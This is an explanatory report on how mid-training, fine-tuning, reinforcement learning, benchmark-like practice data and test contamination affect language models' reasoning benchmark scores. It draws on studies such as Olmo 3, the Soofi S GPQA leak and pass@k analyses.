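# Whether post-training can make a weak base model look strong on reasoning benchmarks, and how to detect it

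## Base models, post-training and reasoning benchmarks

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, usually in mathematics, science or programming, on which researchers compare language models. A model's score depends partly on pre-training, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text, and partly on post-training, the training that follows. The score alone does not separate their effects, so a model with weak pre-training can look strong if its post-training suited the test, while a model with good pre-training can look weak without such preparation. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference between published scores comes from this preparation. They also disagree about whether post-training can add new abilities or only bring out those the model gained in pre-training.

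### How developers make a reasoning model

In pre-training, developers train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers, books and code. This stage supplies most of the model's knowledge and its command of language. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented the process unusually fully in *Olmo 3*, publicly releasing the data and intermediate versions of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The two models have 7 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, so their figures may not hold at larger scale. Developers used 5.5 trillion tokens to pre-train the larger one.

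Mid-training keeps the same training objective but switches to a smaller, selected mixture of text, often rich in mathematics, code and question-and-answer material, which shifts the model's strengths towards those subjects. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. In this report, it means a late part of pre-training, and the "base model" is the model at the end of it. The Olmo 3 mid-training mixture contained 100 billion tokens. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), leading coding models such as Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5 are mid-trained on hundreds of billions.

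Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to instructions. The model still predicts tokens, but only the tokens of the answer count towards its training loss (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025, *Position*). The main change is that the model now responds to a question instead of merely continuing the text. For a reasoning model, the example answers contain long worked solutions.

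When a stronger model wrote those solutions, the procedure is called distillation. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that a student can pick up traits of its teacher, including how it breaks a problem into parts, its formatting and when it stops. The Olmo 3 team fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples and took much of the reasoning in them from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

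Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example solutions. The model makes several attempts at a problem, an automatic checker compares each final answer with the answer key (or runs the code against tests), and training raises the probability of the attempts that pass. Correct answers become more frequent, and the main dispute about this stage is whether anything else changes. Some developers add a step before RLVR. The Olmo 3 team, for example, first trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers and found that reinforcement learning then produced larger gains.

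### What the benchmarks ask, and how testers score them

Five benchmarks recur in the research on this question.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic | A number |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition problems from the larger MATH set | A number or expression |
| AIME | Problems from a yearly American contest for strong high-school students | A whole number from 0 to 999 |
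| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry | One of four options |
| MMLU | Exam-style questions in 57 subjects | One of four options |

Unlike the other benchmarks, MMLU mostly tests knowledge. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert gives the example of a question about American GDP per capita in 1850, and describes such questions as closer to internet trivia than to intelligence, but a good measure of what a model learned during pre-training.

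Testers score answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, they can count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without having the model write anything. Otherwise, the model writes out a solution, and a program extracts the final answer and checks it against the key. Base models cannot reliably handle a question without examples, so testers put solved examples before it, by convention five for MMLU and eight for GSM8K. Testers now almost always give post-trained models the question alone.

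Benchmark scores are also noisy. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each one is worth more than three points. To reduce this noise, Ettinger and colleagues average 32 attempts at each problem. Across three runs of 14 models, they found a typical standard deviation of about 0.5 points on AIME 2024 with this averaging, 0.2 on MMLU and 1.5 on GPQA.

Leading models are now close to the ceiling on several of these benchmarks. Lambert points out that the ceiling is usually 90 to 95% because some answer keys are wrong. Scores near the ceiling no longer distinguish between models. Even Olmo 3, a small open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 95.6 on MATH after supervised fine-tuning, and the longest run of reinforcement learning raised that only to 96.2. The same training raised its score on AIME 2025, where it had more room to improve, from 66.2 to 78.1.

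### Where the base model ends

Base models now often practise answering questions before post-training begins. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) names Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo as models whose developers included instruction data in pre-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes mid-training as, among other things, a warm-up for post-training.

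About 6% of Olmo 3's mid-training mixture is instruction data, including examples from an earlier model's fine-tuning set. Another 8% is reasoning traces, many of them from stronger models, so some distillation took place before post-training began. Ettinger and colleagues trained on an intermediate version of the mixture with and without these two kinds of data, keeping the total length the same. Including them raised the base model's average on mathematics benchmarks from 43.1 to 48.7.

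The full mixture had a much larger effect, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 23.5 before mid-training to 59.8 after it, with less than 2% more tokens. Both versions can be called a "base model". A study that starts from the later version would get much of the cause wrong if it credited all further gains to post-training, or all existing skill to general pre-training.

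### What "weak" can mean

A base model can be weak in the sense that its developers used little compute to train it. The usual estimate of pre-training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, the first stage of pre-training took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations for the larger Olmo 3 model and 2.5 × 10²³ for the smaller, less than a quarter as much.

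"Weak" can also describe a model with high prediction loss on ordinary text, meaning that it assigns low probability to the tokens that come next in documents it has not seen. Researchers often report this loss as perplexity or bits-per-byte, which are the same kind of measurement on different scales. A model may also be called weak because it scores below its rivals after all of them have had the same task-specific training.

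A base model's low score before post-training may reveal little about what it could do if trained to answer questions. Chan and colleagues argue that such a model is trained to produce plausible text, not correct answers. A textbook may follow a question with a wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake, so a base model that answers wrongly may still be continuing the text plausibly. Their argument applies less to base models already trained on large amounts of instruction data.

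A base model can be weak in one of these senses and not in another. Compute depends on the number of training tokens, regardless of their content. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, of which mathematics is a small part. The score after equal training depends on the task and on how well the model's weights tolerate further change.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an earlier and smaller relative of Olmo 3, from different points in its pre-training and gave each the same instruction tuning. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but after tuning it scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They argue that longer pre-training makes a model's weights more sensitive to any later modification. The versions came from a single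 run, so they also differed in learning rate, but the effect reappeared in much smaller models that the team trained from scratch to remove this difference. It did not appear in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, where it may emerge with more pre-training or not at all.

The evidence conflicts on whether a base model's perplexity predicts its performance after fine-tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, produced 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model, all with the same additional token budget but with different data or training objectives. When they compared pairs of variants after fine-tuning, the one with lower perplexity beforehand did worse more than 60% of the time on each of three groups of tasks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes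 Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 models and found that perplexity before fine-tuning did predict performance afterwards.

The difference probably comes from the models tested. Zhang and colleagues used models from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, where gaps in loss are large. The variants in the other experiment were all one size, and some had been trained to fill in missing spans of text instead of predicting the next token, which puts them at a disadvantage on ordinary perplexity even if they are good in other ways. Loss therefore seems a fair guide when models differ greatly in scale but a poor one when they are closely matched. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* found, for example, that bits-per-byte did not reliably predict results after post-training, so it compared candidate base models by putting each through an identical fine-tuning run.

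### Why a score can rise

Contamination, the presence of test questions or close rewordings of them in the training data, can inflate a model's benchmark score, but finding contamination does not prove that the score is inflated. Ettinger and colleagues found complete validation and test sets in popular public datasets. They trained on the mid-training mixture with and without the overlapping material. Removing it lowered scores on some benchmarks, including a mathematics test and the reading comprehension test DROP. However, they had also removed over 60,000 legitimate training examples for DROP, which may explain part of its lower score. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model scored higher on it when trained without the leaked copies, apparently because their format did not match the test's.

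Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a benchmark's kind of task when choosing training data. It involves no leaked questions, and they do not regard it as malpractice. It can be as indirect as picking the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. A more direct case is TinyMATH, part of the Olmo 3 mixture. Its makers generated 100 similar problems, with solutions, for each of the 7,500 problems in the training portion of MATH. In a short trial that mixed this material with an equal amount of web text, the MATH score rose by 13.2 points.

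Better elicitation raises a score without changing what the model can do. The tester may find a clearer prompt, accept more answer formats or allow more attempts. Allowing more attempts raises pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, which cannot fall as k grows. Lambert reports that a formatting mismatch can cut a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. For example, when the Olmo 3 team put special chat markers into mid-training data, the model began to emit them in its answers, the scoring program could no longer read those answers, and the GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0. With the same chat template in ordinary text, the score was 46. Post-training can also work as elicitation when it teaches a model to finish its reasoning and state the answer where the grader looks for it.

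The remaining case is a real gain in ability. The model can now solve problems that it could not solve before with any reasonable prompt or number of attempts, and it also improves on questions that don't resemble its training data. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish between raising the limit of what a model can solve, reaching the old limit more efficiently, and changing the measurement.

In practice, the causes of score gains occur together. Training on TinyMATH, which was built from MATH problems, also raised GSM8K scores by 13.9 points, a gain that is hard to explain by memorization of MATH. The model may have become better at mathematics, or more used to short problems with a single checkable answer. MATH and GSM8K are too similar for their scores to distinguish between these explanations.

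### An invented example

The following figures are invented. Models A and B each take the same benchmark twice, first as released and then after identical training on that kind of task.

| Model (invented) | Tested directly | After the same preparation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 64 |
| B | 48 | 75 |

A buyer who wants to use a model as it comes should choose A, which scores 62 to B's 48. The reason for A's lead hardly matters to this buyer, provided that the work resembles the benchmark and contamination did not produce the score. A buyer with the data and staff to fine-tune a model for this task should choose B, which scores 75 to A's 64 after fine-tuning.

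For a researcher, the useful information is how much each model improved. A gained 2 points from the preparation and B gained 27, which suggests that A had already had most of the practice the preparation provides. If so, A's original 14-point lead is not evidence of a better base model. The figures don't show whether A's head start came from contamination, practice on similar tasks or a familiar answer format, since any of these would leave it with little to gain. Some of B's gain may come from learning how to present an answer rather than from new ability. A may also respond badly to fine-tuning, as the longer-trained OLMo-1B did, so a researcher would want to try more than one training recipe before calling its base weak.

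A forecaster judging the effect of pre-training should compare the scores of 64 and 75 with the compute used for each model. If B used several times as much as A, its 11-point advantage may be only the usual gain from scale. If the two used the same amount, B's developers have probably found better data or methods, which the direct scores did not show. The direct scores are still useful for predicting which products will do well next month. But B's 48 probably won't last even that long, because its developer could add many points with a round of fine-tuning that takes little compute and no new pre-training.

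## The view that score gaps often reflect preparation for the test

Some researchers think that much of the gap between two published scores often comes from how well each developer prepared its model for the test. They argue that, even without cheating, a small amount of well-chosen training data can raise a score by many points, that developers have good reasons to use such data, and that the usual check for leaked questions misses this data because it contains no leaked questions. If so, a short, cheap training run can reverse the ranking of two models.

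This kind of preparation is informally called "benchmaxxing". *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) defines it as optimizing towards a benchmark without its test examples entering the training data. A developer might generate similar questions, tune the model to the answer format or guess what the grader rewards. The paper calls contamination, where the test examples do enter the training data, "benchleaking". The boundary is less clear for paraphrased or translated test questions, which share few words with the originals but may give away the same answers.

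### How far a little data can move a score

Training on the test itself is the extreme form of preparation, and it gives a sense of how much preparation can affect scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been post-trained. The first was trained on 15,000 ordinary reasoning examples, the second on 10,000 such examples plus three copies of each of six complete benchmarks, and the third on 1.2 million ordinary examples.

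| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Minerva Math | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 29.2 | 21.7 | 34.0 | 42.5 |
| 10,000 clean examples plus the tests | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 53.3 |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 62.5 | 60.0 | 37.5 | 61.2 |

Fewer than 4,000 leaked examples raised the average by 10.8 points, although that version trained on less data overall than the first. It beat the model trained on 1.2 million clean examples on Minerva Math and GPQA Diamond, but the clean model did better on the other four benchmarks, including by 20 points on AIME 2025. Ordinary practice on clean data therefore prepared the model better for most of these tests, and a search for leaked questions would not have flagged it.

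### Practice data that contains no test questions

*Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, by Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, is the closest experimental test of this view. They trained models of different sizes under controlled conditions, adding to the training data either the test set itself or synthetic data that resembled the benchmark without containing its questions. They found that this benchmark-adjacent data can inflate a benchmark score as much as training directly on the test set.

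To call a gain "inflation", they needed to separate it from a real improvement in the underlying skill. They did this with a second set of questions, matched to the benchmark in the capability it requires but held out from the preparation. Their Inflation Score measures how much the extra data widens the gap between accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy on this held-out set, compared with a model that did not receive the extra data. Let B be accuracy on the benchmark and H accuracy on the held-out set, with a subscript 1 for the model trained with the extra data and 0 for the model trained without it. The definition then amounts to:

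Inflation Score = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀)

Suppose a model scores 40 on the benchmark and 38 on the held-out set without the extra data, and 60 and 45 with it. The gap grows from 2 points to 15, so the Inflation Score is 13. The model gained 20 points on the benchmark but only 7 on the held-out set. If the extra data had raised both scores by 20 points, the Inflation Score would have been zero, however closely the data resembled the test.

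The accuracy of the subtraction depends on how well the two sets of questions match. If the held-out questions are harder to improve on, for instance because they are longer, a model that has become better at mathematics will gain less on them, and the formula will count the difference as inflation. Matching the sets by capability is meant to prevent this, but the match is never perfect.

Thankaraj and colleagues therefore added a more direct test, Factory-GSM, which changes the surface context of GSM8K questions but keeps the same solution steps. For example, a question about sharing apples could become one about packing machine parts. A model that has learned the arithmetic should still be able to solve the rewritten questions. The models trained on benchmark-adjacent data did substantially worse on them, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts tied to the benchmark's usual wording.

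The study also compared two ways of finding such data before training. Embedding-based decontamination turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removes training examples that lie too close to a test question. Gradient similarity compares how two texts would change the model's weights. When a model takes a small training step on example x, its loss on test question z changes by approximately

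−η ∇L(z) · ∇L(x)

where η is the size of the step and ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point the same way, practice on x lowers the loss on z. Two word problems on different subjects could have distant embeddings and still have similar gradients, because they exercise the same habits. Thankaraj and colleagues found gradient similarity better than embeddings at detecting benchmark-specific training, though still imperfect.

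Finally, they audited 46 open-weight models and found patterns similar to those in the experiment. The audit is weaker evidence about cause than the experiment, because outsiders who examine a released model normally have no version of it trained without the suspect data, so they cannot calculate B₀ − H₀. They can see that the model does unusually well on a familiar benchmark and badly on a matched one, but not how large the gap would have been without that data.

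### What inspection of training data finds

The most direct way to detect preparation is to inspect the training data, if it is available. The simplest filters look for long runs of words that a training example shares with a test question. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from Nvidia, explains that such string matching misses paraphrases, translations and other examples derived from benchmark questions, which can end up in synthetic and curated data.

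The Nemotron developers checked their post-training data against 30 benchmarks. They first used similarity measures, including embeddings, to find possible matches, accepting many false alarms. A language model then judged each pair of training example and test question. The procedure removed 20,671 examples, 14,793 for supervised fine-tuning and 5,878 for reinforcement learning. These examples were only about 0.09% of the data but matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6%, across 22 of the benchmarks.

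Even careful developers miss reworded test questions in their training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes a search of all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pre-training data for examples with the same meaning as a test question. The Olmo 3 team had already tried to remove test questions, but the search still found much more contamination than earlier studies had. The researchers attribute the difference to searching more data.

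All these methods search for training data that closely resembles individual test questions. A set of 100,000 new word problems in the style of GSM8K may contain no close match to any test question, and would then pass. People who hold this view conclude that a clean decontamination report rules out leaked test questions as the cause of a high score, but not preparation for the test, which they consider more common. Outsiders can't measure how often leading developers train on data that resembles benchmark questions, because most developers do not publish their training data.

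### The case of Soofi S

In July 2026 a German consortium of research institutes and companies released Soofi S, a base model with 31.6 billion parameters, about 3.2 billion of them active for each token. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported on 13 July that the model had the highest aggregate scores of any fully open model in both English and German. Shortly afterwards, people examining one of its published training datasets found reworded questions from GPQA, including the Diamond subset, in English and in machine-translated German.

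*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the finding and explained it. The dataset, QA-base, was supposed to hold paraphrased practice questions from the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks, but GPQA has no training portion. Its publishers released all the questions as one file, which the hosting site Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The consortium's software selected files by that label, so it included the GPQA file. A full audit found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model.

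Soofi S was trained on the questions during annealing, its mid-training stage, before any post-training. QA-base made up roughly 0.05% of the annealing data.

It is hard to say how much the leak raised the score. GPQA Diamond rose by 11.1 points during annealing, from 32.3 to 43.4, but HumanEval, a Python programming test, also rose by 18.3 points and the science and mathematics part of MMLU by 9.0. Some of the GPQA rise would probably have happened anyway, and only a second training run without the leaked questions could show how much. The claim most vulnerable to the leak was a 9.6-point lead on GPQA Diamond over Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with the same architecture, which The Decoder had reported at release.

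The leak accounts for little of the overall ranking. The consortium recalculated the averages for all 16 models without GPQA and says the relative rankings did not change. Soofi S still led Olmo 3 32B by 1.5 points in English and the Swiss model Apertus 70B by 5.9 in German. The developers also say that an evaluation by Ellamind on withheld questions confirmed the results, but Ellamind is a member of the consortium.

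The recalculation does not settle the broader question of preparation. The rest of QA-base, which includes reworded practice questions for other benchmarks, was included deliberately. Droste and colleagues compare it to TinyMATH in the Olmo 3 mixture and to similar data in Nemotron 3, so Soofi S was not the only model prepared this way. Soofi S beat Olmo 3 by 10.8 points on HumanEval and 7.4 on MBPP, two widely used Python tests. On LBPP, a programming test designed to limit contamination, it scored 31.0 to Olmo 3's 32.1. We would expect this pattern if familiarity had helped on the older tests, but the evidence is weak because LBPP is a single benchmark and its problems are different.

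The developers had watched the GPQA score during training and noticed nothing unusual, because it rose gradually and by no more than other scores. They now say that reworded and heavily diluted test questions make scores rise slowly, just as real progress does. The questions were found by inspecting the data, which was possible only because the consortium had published it. Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the institutes involved, cited this in defence of the open approach.

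The consortium now keeps a list of the dataset portions approved for training, which would have prevented this mistake. It also screens its final mixtures for runs of words shared with the tests, but this kind of screen tends to miss reworded and translated questions.

### Post-training can revive an old leak

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) tested how continued training changes the effect of leaked test questions, an issue that Soofi S also raises. They used four small base models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and two from Gemma 3, with between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. They trained two copies of each model on a further 25 billion tokens of the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics. For one copy, they also inserted the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP five times into the first 2 billion tokens.

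The contaminated models' scores jumped when the models trained on the test questions, then fell back. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, the contaminated models scored about the same as the clean ones. An evaluator comparing the base models at that point would have found little or no effect from the leak.

The researchers then post-trained both versions on the benchmarks' training questions, which contained no test questions. They used supervised fine-tuning on some copies and reinforcement learning on others. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, a common method that rewards each attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same problem. In nearly every case, the contaminated model again outscored the clean one, by more than 2 points and as much as 4. Continued pre-training had hidden what the models learned from the leak but had not erased it.

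The two methods differed in what they brought back. Kocyigit and Yildirim compared the contaminated model's advantage on GSM8K with its advantage on GSMPlus, an altered version of the same test:

d = (GSM8K advantage) − (GSMPlus advantage)

This has the same form as the Inflation Score. After supervised fine-tuning, the advantage grew on GSM8K but not on GSMPlus, so d was large, and it increased with model size. After GRPO, the advantage grew on both tests, and d decreased with model size. The programming results followed the same pattern, with HumanEval as the test that had not leaked. In most models, supervised fine-tuning also produced a larger advantage on the leaked test than GRPO did.

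Kocyigit and Yildirim infer that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into more general skill. The GSMPlus result is weak evidence for this, because GSMPlus questions are edited versions of GSM8K questions, and a model that remembers the originals may do better on the edits. The programming result is stronger evidence, because HumanEval questions are not edited versions of MBPP questions.

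The effects are also small for tests of this size. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and treating the two scores as independent, as the study does, gives a margin of error of roughly three to four points on the difference between them. That margin does not cover variation between training runs. The agreement across models is therefore stronger evidence than any single result. There is also evidence, discussed later, that Qwen2.5 had already been trained on some benchmark questions before the experiment added more. Both versions would then be contaminated, and the experiment could understate the effect.

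The main consequence for comparing base models is that gains caused by test data leaking into pre-training can be mistaken for gains from post-training. Two developers could apply the same clean fine-tuning to two base models with equal scores and get different results because the test was in one model's pre-training data.

### Traces in recently released models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models or from accidents that the developers disclosed. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for signs of preparation in models released in 2026. It tested two models on 89 software tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and then on MaxxBench's versions of the same tasks, which change a requirement or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. From these scores alone, the drops could reflect either practice on the original tasks or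 greater difficulty in the modified ones.

More specific evidence came from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents complete computer tasks and hidden tests check the result. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro wrote down rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 1. One task asked for a harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions gave no vocal ranges, but K3.1-Pro listed all four that the hidden test checked.

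A broadly trained model might guess conventional vocal ranges, so some of these cases may reflect good inference instead of memory. Inference is less likely to explain the result of an earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker. They edited task files to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept applying the rule.

The clearest traces were in base models. The researchers gave four of them a few solved examples and a test question, and let each model keep writing after it had answered. Some went on to write out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced it completely, with its options and reference answer, and it appeared nowhere in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval this way, including a misspelling in one question, and 80.1% of GSM8K. The researchers then recalculated each model's average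 score on 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced question wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | Original average | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last, but the adjusted score does not measure its ability. Its GSM8K score falls from 91.2 to 17.2, but only 19.9% of the questions still count, so the model must have answered about 86% of those correctly. If it had not seen the remaining questions in training, it is almost as good at grade-school arithmetic as the original score suggested. If it had seen them but failed to recite them, the 86% is inflated too. The recitation proves that the test was in the training data, but not how much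 this raised the score.

The method also cannot detect training on benchmark-adjacent data, which leaves no test question to recite. None of the four models recited any of MATH-500, but this doesn't rule out any amount of training on similar problems.

### Why developers prepare for benchmarks

Developers largely choose the tests on which the public compares their models. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe that the main comparisons have moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blog posts, where developers highlight results on selected benchmarks. A developer can prepare for several tests and announce the ones on which its model did best.

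A higher benchmark score brings attention and customers, practice data costs little compared with pre-training, and using it is unlikely to cause a scandal if it contains no test questions. A developer that doesn't prepare its model looks worse than its rivals even if its base model is better, so each has a reason to prepare regardless of what the others do. Developers differ in money, data, access to strong teacher models and willingness to prepare, so the ranking partly reflects those differences. If they all prepared equally well, scores would rise but the ranking would stay informative.

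Corrections tend to come after the publicity. The Decoder added the account of the Soofi S leak to its article on 24 July, eleven days after reporting the model's lead. Open data made it possible to discover the leak that quickly.

Developers also have reasons to want accurate scores. Customers who try a model on their own work will notice if it is much worse than its scores suggest, and developers need honest measurements to decide what to build next. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that it would stop using a software benchmark it had published in August 2024, citing flawed tests and leakage into training data. OpenAI had treated progress on such tasks as part of what its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI, should track.

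Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the earlier study of training on the test task, believes that AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be repaired, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

### The reply that practice is legitimate

Many developers would accept most of these facts but reject the word "inflation". A mathematics benchmark is a sample of mathematics problems, and working through similar problems is an ordinary way to learn mathematics. On this account, a developer who trains on competition problems ends up with a better model than one who doesn't. Droste and colleagues defend their use of instruction and reasoning data in pre-training on similar grounds, saying that it measurably strengthens the base model's step-by-step reasoning and makes the later move to fine-tuning less abrupt.

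Some of the evidence above supports the reply. In the Qwen2.5-7B experiment, training on 1.2 million ordinary examples raised AIME scores more than training on three copies of the test questions, which is hard to attribute to memorization. Training on TinyMATH, which was built from MATH, also raised GSM8K scores. Even leaked MBPP problems gave small models an advantage on HumanEval after reinforcement learning.

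In contrast, Thankaraj and colleagues found that practice could leave a model unable to solve a problem when its setting changed but its solution did not. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* calls generalization "shallow" when it reaches only new questions from the same distribution and reworded versions of old ones. Both results can be right, because a million varied problems with full solutions may teach something that a narrow set of imitations does not.

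The dispute is partly about what a score is for. Training on the test task can make a model more useful but also make comparisons of base models misleading. In a study of 56 models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attribute much of newer models' advantage over older ones to unequal amounts of this training, though they do not object to it. A developer can answer that choosing the training material is a skill that deserves credit. That is a fair claim about the finished model, but its lead may still not have come from pre-training.

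## The view that post-training can only bring out what pre-training put in

Other researchers accept that post-training raises scores but doubt that it adds much ability. They argue that a base model can already produce correct solutions to many problems it usually gets wrong, and that post-training mostly makes it produce those solutions more often. On this view, post-training can bring a model's performance closer to the limit set by pre-training but can't raise that limit.

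If this view is right, post-training cannot give a truly weak base model a high score on a hard benchmark unless test questions have leaked into the training data. A high score without contamination is then evidence of a good base model. Two models built on the same base may also have very different scores even though they can solve nearly the same problems.

### Why the base model might limit reinforcement learning

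In RLVR, a model learns only from its own attempts. GRPO, the method introduced earlier, gives each attempt a weight, called its advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The group is all the attempts at one problem, and r is 1 for an attempt that passes the check and 0 for one that fails. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing to training. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training uses eight attempts per problem. The chance that at least one of the eight succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%, so the model almost never learns from that problem. If the model solves a problem half the time, more than 99% of groups contain both successes and failures.

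Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, add that there are so many possible texts that a model needs its pre-training to find any correct solution. Attempts that stray far from what it learned in pre-training are mostly nonsense, and reinforcement learning makes them even rarer.

The argument has a gap, because practice on easier problems might raise the success rate on a harder one from one in 1,000 to one in 50, and the harder problem would then begin to contribute to training. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

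### Counting the problems a model can solve

A single-attempt score cannot show whether a model has gained ability or become more reliable. Researchers therefore use pass@k with a large k. Drawing exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy result, so they draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

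C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain only wrong answers. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a model attempts a problem 256 times and gets it right 4 times. Its pass@1 is 4/256, or about 1.6%. The chance that 64 attempts drawn at random from those 256 are all wrong is (192 × 191 × 190 × 189) / (256 × 255 × 254 × 253), or about 0.31, so pass@64 is about 69%. The model will probably solve this problem within 64 attempts, even though the problem looks out of reach in a single attempt.

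Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@64 at the same time, as in this invented benchmark of two problems.

| Model (invented) | Correct out of 256, problem 1 | Correct out of 256, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 4 | 1.6% | 69% |
| After reinforcement learning | 128 | 0 | 25% | 50% |

### Where the base model overtakes the trained one

Yue and colleagues looked for this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that another team had trained with GRPO on the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. They used six benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. They sampled 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the two smallest contest sets. The base models received the same prompt as the trained models, with no solved examples.

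The trained models did better when k was small, but as k grew, the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two other trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, began nearly 30 points ahead of their bases on AIME 2024, but the bases eventually overtook them too.

The trained models also solved few problems that their bases could not. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 consecutive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

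Yue and colleagues then ran their own training, using 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and testing on 821 others.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
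| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The single-attempt score on MATH-500 more than doubled, while pass@256 hardly changed. Two developers who trained this base model for different lengths of time would publish different scores for models that can solve much the same problems.

The evidence that training reduces the number of solvable problems is less consistent. On Omni-MATH, pass@256 fell steadily with longer training. But on MATH-500, all six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared scored 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model at k = 256, a difference of one to six problems. These were short runs on small models, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model would eventually surpass its base with much more training.

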